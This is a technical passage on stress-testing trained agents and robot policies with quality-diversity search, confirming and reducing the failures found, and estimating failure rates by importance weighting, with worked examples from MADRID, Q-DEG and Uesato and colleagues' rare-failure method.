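Samvelyan and colleagues' method, MADRID, uses MAP-Elites to test an already trained agent. They applied it to TiZero, which plays simulated 11-a-side football and had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster. Each outfield player runs its own copy of the policy, while the game software controls the goalkeepers. A level sets the starting positions of the 20 outfield players and the ball. Each run ends when either side scores or after 128 steps, compared with 3,000 steps in a full match.

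The features are the ball's two starting coordinates, which divide the pitch into 160 cells. The archive's third dimension is the reference policy, for which Samvelyan and colleagues used 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and the game's easy, medium and hard built-in players. Each of these 51 policies has its own map of the pitch, which makes 8,160 cells in total.

The score is an estimate of regret. With V(A, B) as the result for team A against team B, equal to 1 if A scores, −1 if B scores and 0 otherwise,

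regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero).

Both terms have TiZero as the opponent, so the score measures how much better the reference policy does than TiZero from the same starting position. The score is an average over four repetitions because the game includes chance events. Mutation shifts the players and the ball by small random amounts, which can move a level into a neighbouring cell.

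Two simpler methods served as baselines for MADRID. One drew random levels and kept no archive, and its average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero is better than the reference policies from most positions. The other kept the archive but filled it with new random levels instead of mutated ones. It matched MADRID at first and then fell behind, so mutating stored levels helped.

In about 90% of the levels that MADRID found, a nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero. The reference policy scored in about 70% of cases, and most of the rest ended without a goal. Using later versions of TiZero as the reference policy exposed more serious weaknesses than using earlier ones. Each search of 5,000 iterations took about eight and a half days on one GPU, so running three random seeds for each of 51 reference policies took roughly 1,300 GPU-days.

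The researchers then watched the highest-scoring levels and described 11 types of failure. In one, TiZero passes to a teammate who is clearly offside and gives away a free kick, while the reference policy keeps the ball, runs on and scores. In another, TiZero shoots into its own goal from a position where the reference policies counterattack. TiZero also sprints all the time, so it often shoots badly. In another failure, three of its defenders failed to stop an opponent who ran slowly past them.

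These are tactical mistakes by an agent with one objective, so none of them is default-goal collapse. The constant sprinting comes closest because the habit persists where it no longer works. The archive also did not sort the mistakes by type. The ball's position describes where a failure starts, and a mistake such as an offside pass can happen in many parts of the pitch, so it could fill dozens of the 8,160 cells. A person still had to watch the runs to tell the types apart.

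### Q-DEG: changing the scene around a fixed instruction

In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied diverse search to robots that follow instructions. Their method, Q-DEG, keeps the instruction fixed and changes the scene, whereas Q-DIG searches over wordings of an instruction. They tested pi-0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and pi-0.5 on the ten tasks of LIBERO's spatial suite.

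Each scene has 25 adjustable numbers. Fifteen set the camera's position and angle, the light's position, and the colours of the table background and reflections. The other ten are the coordinates of objects on the table. Random changes to these coordinates can contradict the instruction. For example, if the task is to pick up the bowl next to the plate, the bowl and the plate must stay close together. An optimisation program therefore repairs each invalid layout with the smallest change that makes it match the instruction again, and the search's reward is reduced in proportion to the size of the repair.

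The robot attempts each scene four times, and the scene's score is the robot's failure rate, except that a scene scores zero if all four runs fail. Zhao and colleagues wanted scenes that the robot sometimes solves, because they later used its successful runs as training data.

Q-DEG groups scenes by the model's activations instead of by hand-chosen features such as object distance. At the start of each run, it records the activations of the last layer before the model produces an action and compresses them to two numbers, which account for about half of the variation in the activations. These numbers define a grid of 100 by 100 cells, so scenes that produce similar activations fall in the same cell. The tester doesn't have to guess which features matter, but there is no plain description of what a cell represents.

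The search also uses a more complex rule than MAP-Elites to decide where to look next. Each cell has a threshold that starts at zero, and the reward for a new scene is its failure rate minus the threshold. If the failure rate is higher than the threshold, the threshold then moves a tenth of the way towards it. A scene that fails in three of four runs gets a reward of 0.75 in a fresh cell, but after ten such scenes in the same cell, an eleventh gets only about 0.26. An optimiser called CMA-ES uses these rewards to shift the distribution from which it draws new scenes, so the search gradually moves away from areas it has already explored. When the optimiser stops making progress, it restarts from a scene in the archive.

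Each search had a budget of 3,200 runs, enough for 800 scenes. Even if every scene landed in a different cell, the search would fill only 8% of a grid.

### Random, failure-maximising and diverse search compared

Zhao and colleagues gave the same budget to two other searches. One drew scenes at random from a narrow range around the standard layout. The other used CMA-ES to maximise the failure rate alone. They counted the scenes in which the robot failed at least once and succeeded at least once, and used a separate image model to measure how different the scenes looked.

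Random search found scenes similar to the standard ones, and few of them made the two stronger models fail. For pi-0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT, the failure-maximising search found about as many usable scenes as Q-DEG, but its scenes clustered around a few layouts. Q-DEG's scenes were more varied for all three models. For pi-0.5, the hardest model to make fail, Q-DEG also found more usable scenes than the failure-maximising search.

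Random search, by contrast, sampled uniformly over the full range of each number. After 3,200 runs, it had found no usable scenes for pi-0-FAST, an average of 29.0 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179.3 for pi-0.5. The sampled scenes were varied, but so unlike the training data that the models usually failed every run.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its own successful runs in the scenes that each search had found, holding back a fifth of the scenes for testing. The table gives pi-0.5's success rates in per cent.

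| Test scenes | Original model | Fine-tuned on random scenes | Fine-tuned on failure-maximising scenes | Fine-tuned on Q-DEG scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default tasks | 98.4 | 85.6 | 93.6 | 95.6 |
| Random search | 77.4 | 78.0 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| Failure-maximising search | 55.0 | 49.4 | 69.2 | 58.0 |
| Q-DEG | 38.0 | 61.8 | 70.5 | 81.8 |

The original model succeeded in 98.4% of trials on the default tasks but only 38.0% on the held-out Q-DEG scenes, and fine-tuning raised success there to 81.8%. Of the three fine-tuned models, the one trained on Q-DEG scenes did best in three of the four rows, though the original model was better on the default tasks. On the failure-maximising scenes, training on Q-DEG scenes raised success by only three percentage points, so the diverse search probably covered those few layouts sparsely.

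An older study, *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020), compares how widely each kind of search explores. It tested a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick while the robot guesses which object the person wants and helps the arm towards it. The searches varied the objects' positions and the errors in a simulated person's steering, and scored each scenario by the time taken, up to ten seconds. They grouped scenarios into cells by the distance between the intended object and the nearest other object, and by either the amount of steering error or an estimate of how rational the person appeared. The table shows the share of cells that each search filled after 10,000 scenarios.

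| Features | Random | Failure-maximising (CMA-ES) | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object distance and steering error, two objects | 48.4% | 38.9% | 63.0% |
| Object distance and steering error, three objects | 41.9% | 34.5% | 57.4% |
| Object distance and apparent rationality, two objects | 22.3% | 24.8% | 62.8% |

With steering error as the second feature, the failure-maximising search, CMA-ES, covered even less than random search. But a cell counts as filled even if the robot succeeded quickly, so coverage measures variety, not failure. Based on the total scores for two objects and steering error, the average time in a filled cell was about 7.6 seconds for CMA-ES, 7.1 for MAP-Elites and 6.4 for random search. CMA-ES therefore found cases that were slightly worse for the robot, but in fewer cells.

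Neither study measured collapse. In Q-DEG, the robot always received the scene's own instruction, and any failure counted, from a missed grasp to a badly placed bowl. Its scoring rule would also hide strong collapse. If a robot falls back on its default goal in 90% of runs and succeeds in the rest, there is a 66% chance that all four runs fail and the scene scores zero. The joystick robot did get stuck at the wrong object, but it was never told the goal and had to guess it.

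### An archive for collapse

An archive for finding collapse can use three features: the instructed goal, the default goal, and the distance between them in the level. No published search appears to have used this combination. To isolate collapse, each cell's score is regret multiplied by the share of runs that end at that cell's default goal.

Suppose the hypothetical maze agent has 18 possible instructed goals (balls, keys and squares in six colours) and an earlier search has identified two defaults, the red ball and the yellow door. The tester divides the shortest-path distance into four bands of 1 to 4, 5 to 9, 10 to 14, and 15 or more steps. The red ball cannot be both the instructed goal and the default, so there are 17 × 4 cells with the red ball as the default and 18 × 4 with the yellow door, or 140 in total.

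Goals and defaults need separate axes because an agent may treat them differently. It might confuse a green ball with a red ball in any layout, yet go to the ball instead of a green key only when the ball is nearby. Distance also helps rule out near misses. An agent that ends at a ball beside the key may have narrowly missed the key, but that is an unlikely explanation when the ball is 15 steps away.

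One set of runs can score a level in two cells if the level contains the default goals for both. Suppose the best policy always reaches the green key, and the agent reaches it in 10% of runs, the red ball in 60% and the yellow door in 30%. Regret is 0.9, so the level scores 0.54 in the red-ball cell and 0.27 in the yellow-door cell.

The main difference from standard MAP-Elites is that the tester can choose a cell first and then build a level to fit it, placing the two objects at the required distance and checking the result with a solver. Mouret and Clune point out that a program that can step directly through the features like this can search them exhaustively and does not need MAP-Elites.

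This also avoids a problem that Fontaine and Nikolaidis describe, where uniformly random object positions produce mostly mid-range distances. In an empty 10-by-10 grid room, only about 1.4% of random placements put two objects 15 or more steps apart, so a random search would barely test the longest band.

Mutation is still useful within a cell, because each cell covers thousands of wall layouts and starting squares, and collapse may occur in only a few of them. Mutation can also reuse a discovery from one cell in another. If a wall layout leads the agent away from a green key, the search can keep the layout and change the instruction to "go to the green square". The new case then belongs to a different cell and competes only with the case stored there.

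The number of cells has to fit the number of test cases the search can run. The maze search estimated earlier, with 156,000 test cases at ten runs each, could try about 1,100 in each of the 140 cells. A robot study with Q-DEG's budget of 3,200 runs could try only 320 test cases at ten runs each, so it would make sense to drop the distance axis. The default usually depends on the scene, so ten scenes with five alternative objects in each would make 50 cells, with about six layouts per cell.

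### What empty cells mean

Mouret and Clune write that a cell can stay empty either because no solution with those features exists or because the search never produced one. The archive should allow readers to distinguish these two situations from each other and from a third, in which the search tried many cases and the agent did well in all of them. It should therefore store the highest-scoring case in each cell, even when that score is close to zero, along with the number of test cases run and the number the solver rejected.

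The table shows part of such an archive for the red-ball default, with invented numbers. Each entry gives the highest score, then the number of test cases run.

| Instructed goal | 1–4 steps apart | 5–9 steps | 10–14 steps | 15 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green key | 0.72 (1,100) | 0.64 (1,100) | 0.02 (1,100) | empty (0; solver rejected 300) |
| Green ball | 0.88 (1,100) | 0.85 (1,100) | 0.79 (1,100) | 0.03 (6) |
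| Red ball | impossible | impossible | impossible | impossible |

The impossible cells give no information about the agent, and neither does the empty green-key cell, because the agent never ran there. Every proposed route may have been too long for the time limit, or perhaps the generator builds long mazes badly and a different generator would fill the cell. With only six test cases, the score of 0.03 for a distant green ball is almost as uninformative, especially since the neighbouring cell scores 0.79.

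The score of 0.02 for the green key at 10 to 14 steps is better evidence that collapse is rare there, because the search tried 1,100 layouts and could start from strong examples in the next cell. It still does not rule collapse out. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) explains that searching for failures works on much larger systems than exhaustive verification does, but generally cannot prove that no failures exist.

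A low score can also result from a feature that nobody thought to include in the search. Fontaine and Nikolaidis expected failures when objects were close together or the steering was poor. They also found that the robot never reached its target when one object stood directly behind another, even with nearly perfect steering. The robot stopped at the nearer object because the program's cost for remaining distance dropped sharply close to any object. When they removed that part of the cost, the robot reached the right object. They suggest adding object alignment as a feature and searching again.

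The maze archive could miss a similar pattern. If the agent collapses only when the ball lies on its path to the key, most layouts in a cell will score low whatever the distance. Once the tester notices that the few high-scoring levels share this property, they can add it as a fourth feature.

The archive has no cell for a collapse towards a goal missing from the default axis, so such a collapse doesn't appear even as an empty cell. The tester can add one more value to that axis, "any other goal", and score levels there by the largest share of runs that end at a single unlisted goal. The archive can then store a level where the agent keeps walking to an unlisted blue square.

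## Confirming and sorting the failures found

A search adds a case to its archive when the agent does badly in a handful of runs. Some cases are collapses, some are other kinds of failure, and some come only from unlucky runs. The tester has to tell them apart before counting them.

### Why the worst results look worse than they are

Suppose the maze agent has a true failure rate of 30% on each of 1,000 tests, and the search runs each test four times. The probability that any one test fails at least three times is

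4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.084,

so about 84 of the tests will look at least 75% bad, and about eight of those will fail every run. The search keeps the 84 and drops the others, although all 1,000 are equally hard. If the tester runs the 84 again, they will fail about 30% of the time. This selection bias is also known as the winner's curse.

Extra runs reduce the bias without removing it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for systems that propose several changes to a language model and keep the one that measures best. In the simplest case, the best-looking of K candidates overstates its true value on average by

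(1 − h²) × σ × κ_K,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ_K is how many standard deviations the highest of K normally distributed scores usually lies above the average. Suppose 1,000 tests have true failure rates averaging 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the search runs each one 20 times. Chance adds about as much variance again, so h² is 0.5 and σ is about 14 points. With κ at about 3.24, the worst-looking test appears to fail 76% of the time, but its true rate is probably nearer 53%.

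An archive that replaces a stored case only when a new one scores higher adds to the problem, because a lucky score stays until something beats it. Flageat and Cully (*Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, 2023) warn that the final archive of a MAP-Elites search can consist mostly of lucky entries. They rerun every stored solution 512 times and build a "corrected" archive from the medians, whereas earlier studies averaged 50 reruns. For tests that end in success or failure, the average is better because the median only shows which outcome was more common.

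The remedy is to select on one set of runs and measure on another. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) adds that this works only if the measurements are unbiased. If the detector counts any run that passes close to the red ball as ending there, the search will collect levels where the route to the key passes close to the ball, and the detector will make the same mistake on fresh runs.

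### The average over the worst levels

A common summary of an agent's weak spots is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share α of outcomes. For a return Z with cumulative distribution function F, *Return Capping* (2025) defines it in two steps:

VaR_α(Z) = min{z : F(z) ≥ α},

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_x(Z) dx.

VaR is the return at the cutoff for the worst share of episodes, and CVaR is the average of the returns at or below that cutoff. When episodes are scored by cost instead of return, the worst share is the one with the highest costs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) estimates CVaR from 100 episodes by averaging the ten highest costs.

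When episodes can only succeed or fail, the worst tenth of episodes are all failures for any agent that fails at least 10% of the time, so measuring success on them doesn't distinguish between such agents. *No Regrets* therefore looks for the worst levels instead. It runs the agent ten times on each of 10,000 random solvable levels, picks the α% with the lowest success rates, reruns the agent on them and reports the average success rate from the second round.

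Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, trained simulated four-legged robots to walk on uneven terrain with 14 training methods, then tested each agent on 2,048 random levels in two passes of four episodes. They chose the worst 25% of levels on the first pass and scored them on the second, then swapped the passes and averaged the two results. This method, called cross-fitting, uses every run for both selection and scoring.

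In their simulation of 2,000 levels, each with a true success rate of 0.5, about 125 levels will have no successes in four episodes and about 500 will have one. The worst 500 levels are then the 125 with none and 375 of those with one, and their average observed success rate is 0.19. The cross-fitted estimate is 0.49, close to the true rate.

Results for real agents differ between robots. On the W01-TEK robot, agents trained on plain random terrain succeeded in 84.5% of episodes on the easier random levels and 84.6% on the worst quarter of those levels, so the levels that looked worst in one pass were no harder than the others in the next. Ranking and scoring the levels on the same four episodes would have put the worst quarter at about 62% even if all the levels were equally hard. On the Barkour robot, the same method scored 20.9% overall and 13.4% on the worst quarter, so some levels there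 were harder.

Cross-fitting has a smaller error in the other direction. Four episodes are not enough to identify the worst quarter of levels exactly, so the selection includes some ordinary levels and makes the agent look slightly better than it is. Nobody appears to have measured collapse this way, which would mean ranking levels by the default-goal rate on one pass and measuring that rate on the other.

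Gilewicz and colleagues also needed a rule for which levels are solvable, because on three of the five robots no method solved more than 5% of the levels at full difficulty. They test the trained agents in two passes. They count a level as solvable if any agent succeeds on it at least once in one pass, and score the agents on the other. With 14 methods and five training runs of each, every level gets 280 attempts per pass. Using the same pass for both steps would inflate the scores, because each chosen level would be guaranteed at least one success. However, the rule would drop levels on which all the agents collapse towards a shared default, as would any check that relies on reference policies.

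### Five checks, in order

Suppose a search finds a level where the maze agent, told to go to the green key, ended at the red ball in all four runs. Five checks can show whether this is default-goal collapse, and each relies on the one before. Researchers have used versions of these checks on separate agents, but no published study appears to have applied the whole sequence to failures found by a search.

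The tester reruns the level, perhaps 30 times. If 26 runs end at the ball, the failure is real, with an estimated rate of 87%. If nine do, the case is much weaker. If none do, the tester drops the case but still counts it among the search's false alarms.

Reruns to confirm a failure need new random seeds. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) defines a test case as a starting state plus a key that fixes every later chance event, so all its reruns are identical. A failure found this way may depend on one unusual sequence of events. Many large benchmarks do not rerun cases. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a robot policy attempted each of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants once and succeeded on 80.03%. The average is sound, but one attempt can't show whether the policy would fail the same variant again.

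The tester should show that the goal is reachable. The search's solver found a route to the key, but it saw the whole map. A successful run by another policy with the same view and time limit as the tested policy is better evidence. Betten and colleagues accept a test only if at least one policy in a set passes it. If none does, the case is unconfirmed, and the tester should list it separately instead of calling it impossible.

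*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach from earlier research that needs no second policy. The tester makes a level easier and checks whether an agent that solved the original fails the easier version. For example, removing a wall leaves every old route to the key open, so if the agent reached the key before the change but goes to the ball afterward, the failure was avoidable.

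The tester should also record the instruction the policy received, to rule out a mix-up like the one in Zhou and colleagues' evaluation code.

Confirming default-goal collapse requires showing that the agent headed for the default goal, because an agent that wanders can bump into the red ball by accident. If the shortest path to the ball is 12 steps and the agent takes 13, it was almost certainly heading there. If it takes 90, the case looks more like inability. If the agent walks directly to an object that is neither the ball nor the instructed goal, that suggests it misread the instruction or has a default that nobody has listed.

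Chen and colleagues sorted their 381 robot-arm trials by watching them, and a second person independently labelled 117. The two agreed on 90.6% when they judged only whether the arm followed a familiar behaviour, but on 73.5% when they used all seven detailed labels. As an automatic check on the Goal suite, a program stretched the paths in time to align them with the recorded demonstrations, then found the demonstration closest to each path. The result matched the human label in 87 of 99 usable cases.

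Some cases can't show collapse because the familiar behaviour would also satisfy the new request. When Chen and colleagues excluded two groups of trials where this could happen, the share that followed a familiar behaviour rose from 69% to 87%.

**Removing or moving the default object** (here, the ball) tests whether it caused the failure. If the agent now reaches the key, the ball was the cause, as with some of the robot failures in LIBERO-CF. If the agent still fails, at least part of the problem is that it can't reach the key. Removing some other object serves as a control.

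Moving the ball shows what the default goal is tied to. If the agent goes to the ball's new square, it is pursuing the ball. If it goes to the old square, it is pursuing a place or repeating a route. Swapping the ball with another object separates these explanations in the same way.

When an agent asked for the key goes to the red ball instead, the ball may be its default goal. To check, the tester tells the agent to go to the ball in the same level and compares its paths with those from the failed test. If the two sets of paths differ no more than repeated runs under one instruction do, the request for the key had no visible effect. If the agent started towards the key in the failed test and then turned back to the ball, the request had some influence but not enough to change where the agent ended up. If the agent can't reach the ball even when asked to, its earlier arrivals there were probably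 accidental.

Fang and colleagues made a similar comparison for pi-0.5, plotting where the gripper closed in 50 trials under each instruction. With the training instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the training object. With a different instruction, they spread over that object and the requested one, and with no instruction they were mostly on the training object. The instruction therefore influenced some of the policy's choices.

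A tester with access to the policy's internals can also change them directly. Chen and colleagues replaced pi-0.5's internal state at every step with one computed from another task's scene and instruction. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, and in none of 200 control runs. It never completed the other task, so the test shows that this state steers the choice of target, but not that changing it restores the skill.

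### Reducing a case and grouping the duplicates

A confirmed level may contain forty pieces of wall and five objects, most of them irrelevant to the failure. Delta debugging, a method software engineers use to shrink a failing input, can remove the irrelevant ones. For the maze, a program would remove half the removable parts and rerun the agent. If the agent still goes to the ball, the program keeps the smaller level. Otherwise it tries removing the other half, then smaller groups of parts. It stops when removing any single part makes the failure disappear. The resulting level is called "1-minimal", though a different order of removals might have produced a smaller one.

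Standard delta debugging runs each candidate only once, which doesn't work when outcomes vary. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, adapted it for an elevator controller and a small wheeled robot that follows a track. Their basic version groups the original test's failures and picks the most common group. It then runs each reduced candidate 30 times and uses statistical tests to check that it fails as often as the original and in the same way. A faster version runs each candidate once, and does the 30 runs only if the failure doesn't recur or to verify the final result. The elevator tests contained 3,105 to 6,558 passengers. The reduced tests reproduced the failures more reliably than the originals, probably because the removed passengers had added randomness.

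When shrinking a level that causes a collapse, the program must check that runs still end at the default goal, since any other failure would be a different case. It must keep the green key and the ball, and run the solver after every removal, because deleting a blue key could leave the green one behind a door that can't be opened. The tester should also compare each candidate with the original level instead of the previous candidate, so that a series of small drops doesn't go unnoticed. With 30 runs each, a drop from 30 collapses to 26 is not statistically significant.

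Reduction also exposes duplicates. Fifty different mazes may all shrink to one room with a ball near the start and a wall in front of the key. A tester can group cases that share the instructed goal, the default goal and the features that survive reduction. Mazouni and colleagues argue that a developer learns less from many similar failures, such as near-identical car crashes, than from a few different ones, so they group tests by how the agent behaves. Betten and colleagues keep only the hardest test in each such group.

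The number of kinds of failure depends on the grouping rule. Valle and colleagues grouped the wheeled robot's failures with a standard clustering method, which split them into three kinds, although the standard deviation of their positions was only 5 cm. Another method put them all in one group. A tester should therefore choose the rule before looking at the results.

### Cases used for retraining

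Training the agent on the failures found often helps, as it did with the Q-DEG scenes. Afterwards, developers can no longer use those cases to test whether the weakness is gone, because the agent may have learned the right behaviour only for those levels. The cases are still useful for checking that an old failure has not returned.

Holding back some cases only helps if they differ from the ones used in training. If fifty mazes that shrink to the same room are split at random between training and testing, the agent will train on near-copies of its test cases. The tester should group the cases first and hold back whole groups, then run a new search against the retrained agent, since the old search targeted the weaknesses of the earlier policy.

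Chen and colleagues tried to correct pi-0.5 without training on the LIBERO-PRO test layouts. They made new demonstrations by mirroring and shifting scenes from the training data, so that the same instruction required different movements. Average success on tests with swapped object positions rose from 36% to 59%. In an early attempt, they mirrored the object scenes front to back, and success on the ordinary object tasks fell from 94% to 24%. They suggest that the mirrored scenes looked too much like the originals for the policy to produce the right movement in each. A retrained agent should therefore be tested on the ordinary tasks again as well.

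### What to report

Publishing only the successful search repeats the selection bias on a larger scale. If ten searches ran and one found a collapse, readers need to know about the other nine. A report should contain:

- the agent's exact version, and the evidence used to name its default goals, such as training counts or runs with a blank instruction
- the score, the generator, the permitted edits and the rule for stopping the search
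- the full budget, including runs on discarded cases, reference policies, reruns and reductions
- every search attempted, with its random seed, including those that found nothing, and the result of random sampling with the same budget
- the number of cases at each stage: proposed, rejected as unsolvable, run, archived, confirmed on fresh runs and confirmed as collapse
- the score that got each case into the archive next to its score on fresh runs, with the number of runs and a confidence interval
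- how the tester showed that each goal was reachable, and which reference policies failed
- the result of each of the five checks, and how far human labellers agreed
- the failures that turned out not to be collapse, sorted by cause where possible
- any cases with disputed success labels, scored both ways, as in RoboSeed, where three disputed tasks moved the overall result only between 80.01% and 80.04%
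- the grouping rule, and the number of cases before and after grouping
- the reduced levels themselves, with instructions and seeds, in a form that others can run
- which cases the developers used for retraining

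## Estimating how often the failures occur

Before relying on an agent, users will want to know how often it would collapse in ordinary use. A search might find forty confirmed collapses, but that count does not give the rate, because the search deliberately looked for failures. A failure rate always refers to a target distribution, the mix of test cases that people expect the agent to meet. Researchers disagree about which target distribution to use, but once the tester has picked one, importance weighting, a standard statistical method, can recover the rate from a biased search.

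### Why the search overstates the rate

Suppose the hypothetical maze agent will work in levels where the red ball lies on the way to the green key 1% of the time. In these on-route levels it collapses in 60% of runs. In the other 99%, the ordinary levels, it collapses in 0.1%. Its true collapse rate is

0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00699, or about 0.7%.

Now suppose a search tries on-route and ordinary levels equally often. The share of its runs that collapse is

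0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.3005, or about 30%,

which is 43 times too high. Nothing is wrong with the runs themselves. The search simply ran on-route levels fifty times as often as the agent would meet them.

Fresh reruns remove the selection bias from lucky scores, but they still use the levels that the search chose. The tester therefore has to weight each run by the frequency of its kind of level in the target distribution, divided by that kind's frequency in the search. An on-route level gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and an ordinary level gets 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. In 2,000 runs, half on each group, the tester would expect 600 collapses in on-route levels and one in an ordinary level. The weighted total is 600 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98 = 13.98, and dividing by 2,000 gives 0.00699, the true rate.

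That single collapse in an ordinary level counts as much as 99 collapses in on-route levels. Without it, the estimate would be 0.6%, and with a second it would be 0.8%. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the levels where the agent rarely fails.

### The weighted estimate

In general, let P(x) be the probability of test case x in the target distribution and Q(x) its probability in the search distribution, which describes what the search actually tries. Let f(x) be the probability that the agent collapses on x, since the same test case can end differently in different runs. The rate to estimate is p = Σ P(x) f(x), summed over all test cases. The tester draws n test cases from Q, runs the agent once on each, and records c_i = 1 if run i collapses and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

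p̂ = (1/n) Σ_i w_i c_i, with w_i = P(x_i) / Q(x_i).

On average, each term of this sum equals

Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × f(x) = Σ P(x) f(x) = p,

because Q cancels. The estimate is therefore correct on average for any search distribution, good or bad, provided that Q(x) is above zero wherever the agent could collapse on a test case from the target distribution. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a lecture on the method, recommends the safer rule of keeping Q above zero wherever P is.

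The tester also has to know both probabilities for every test case that ran.

### The best search distribution

Although any valid Q gives the right answer on average, a poor one may need an enormous number of runs. The variance of one weighted outcome is

Σ P(x)² f(x) / Q(x) − p².

Only the first part depends on Q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and because the probabilities Q(x) add up to 1,

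Σ P(x)² f(x) / Q(x) ≥ [Σ P(x) √f(x)]².

The two sides are equal when Q(x) is proportional to P(x) √f(x), so this is the best search distribution. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. Textbook versions, such as Owen's, often leave out the square root, which is correct when the agent either always fails or always succeeds on a given test case. The square root is needed when the agent's moves sometimes slip, because it can then fail on one run of a level and succeed on another.

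The square root makes a large difference in the maze example. The table shows how many runs the tester would need for a standard error of one tenth of the true rate.

| How the search spends its runs | Share on on-route levels | Share of runs that collapse | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the target distribution | 1% | 0.7% | 14,200 |
| In proportion to P × f | 86% | 52% | 14,200 |
| Half on each group | 50% | 30% | 4,200 |
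| In proportion to P × √f | 20% | 12% | 3,000 |

The search without the square root collapses in about half of its runs, but it is no more precise than random sampling. Setting Q(x) = P(x) f(x) / p makes the first part of the variance equal to p whenever f(x) is above zero everywhere, and random sampling gives the same value. A search can therefore produce many collapses without giving a better estimate of how common they are.

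The best search distribution reduces the number of runs needed by less than a factor of five here, because a seventh of all collapses are scattered across ordinary levels, where no search can target them. If the agent collapsed in only 0.001% of ordinary runs, the best search would need about 230 runs and random sampling about 16,500.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

The best search distribution depends on f, which nobody knows in advance. A tester could train a network to predict f from the agent's failures, but a good agent produces too few. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind solved this by training the network on failures from earlier versions of the same agent, which fail more often. They were the first to demonstrate the method, using two simulated agents of that time.

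One agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other had to keep a humanoid body with 21 degrees of freedom standing and failed if the body fell. The starting condition was the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial pose. To make failures rare, the researchers also trained the driver on sharper turns, which cut its failures roughly twentyfold, and gave the humanoid demonstrations to learn from, which cut its failures roughly fourfold. A typical humanoid agent then fell once in 110,000 runs, after fewer than 300,000 runs of training.

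The failure predictor is a neural network that learns to predict whether a version of the agent failed, given the starting condition, how far training had gone, and how much random noise the training added to the agent's actions. Uesato and colleagues trained it on the last 150,000 training runs for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid, so they needed no extra runs. They skipped the earliest runs, in which the agents failed almost constantly.

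The method assumes that weaker versions of the agent fail on the same starting conditions as the final one, only more often. Suppose the failure probability is g(x) × h(version), where g describes how hard the starting condition x is and h how weak the version is. A version that fails a hundred times as often gives a hundred times as many failures for learning g. The network may get h badly wrong for the final agent, but this error multiplies every prediction by the same number, so it changes neither which starting conditions look riskiest nor the weighted estimate.

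They first used the predictor to find failures. The program drew 1,000 starting conditions for driving, or 10,000 for the humanoid, and ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk. It repeated this until the agent failed. They compared this method with random testing and with replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. The table gives the median number of runs needed to find one failure across five agents in each task, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

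| Task | Random testing | Replayed training failures | Failure predictor | Median saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | no usable cases | 5 (3–11) | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 33 (19–56) | 3,100 times |

Replay sometimes found no failures, because an agent can learn to handle the exact cases it trained on while still failing on others. Training the predictor took 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. Including that time, the speedup over random testing falls to 27 times for driving and 61 times for the humanoid. Random testing would have taken 77 hours on average to find one humanoid fall.

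Finding failures does not give a rate, so for that they used the predictor differently. With f̂(x) as its prediction:

1. Draw a starting condition from the target distribution.
2. Accept it with probability √f̂(x). Otherwise draw another. This takes almost no time, since the agent does not run.
3. Run the agent on the accepted case. If it fails, add 1/√f̂(x) to a running total.
4. After n runs, divide the total by n and multiply it by the average of √f̂ over a large number of fresh draws from the target distribution.

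This procedure samples cases in proportion to P(x) √f̂(x), which is the best distribution if the predictor is accurate. The average in the last step turns 1/√f̂(x) into the full weight P(x) / Q(x). An inaccurate predictor makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, as long as every prediction stays above a positive minimum.

The researchers first measured the true failure rates with 5 million random runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid, then counted how often each method's estimate came within a factor of three of the true rate. To do so 95% of the time, the predictor-based method needed 750 runs for driving and 15,000 for the humanoid, while random testing needed 11,000 and 510,000. These savings, about 14 and 34 times, are far smaller than the savings in finding a failure, because a failure search can keep returning to the worst starting conditions, whereas an estimate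 has to cover every region where the agent fails.

They also ranked 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. By the end of the evaluation, random testing had found no failures in 36 of the 50, so choosing among those 36 meant picking at random. Choosing by the weighted estimates gave a version more than three times as reliable. Taking the last version would not have been a good substitute, because reliability rose and fell during training.

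### What later work has added

Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, independently tested the predictor on a simulated car that learned to brake for an obstacle. Its performance varied widely between training runs. They attributed this to unsteady training, which may make the agent's early failures a poor guide to those of the final version. Still, with a slippery patch on the road, random testing took an average of 30,298 runs to find a failure, twice the number used in training, while the predictor took 24. A simple statistical model of where past failures had occurred, a mixture of bell-shaped curves, took six. They used that model only to find failures, but a tester could also use it to compute weights, because its formula gives the probability of every case it draws.

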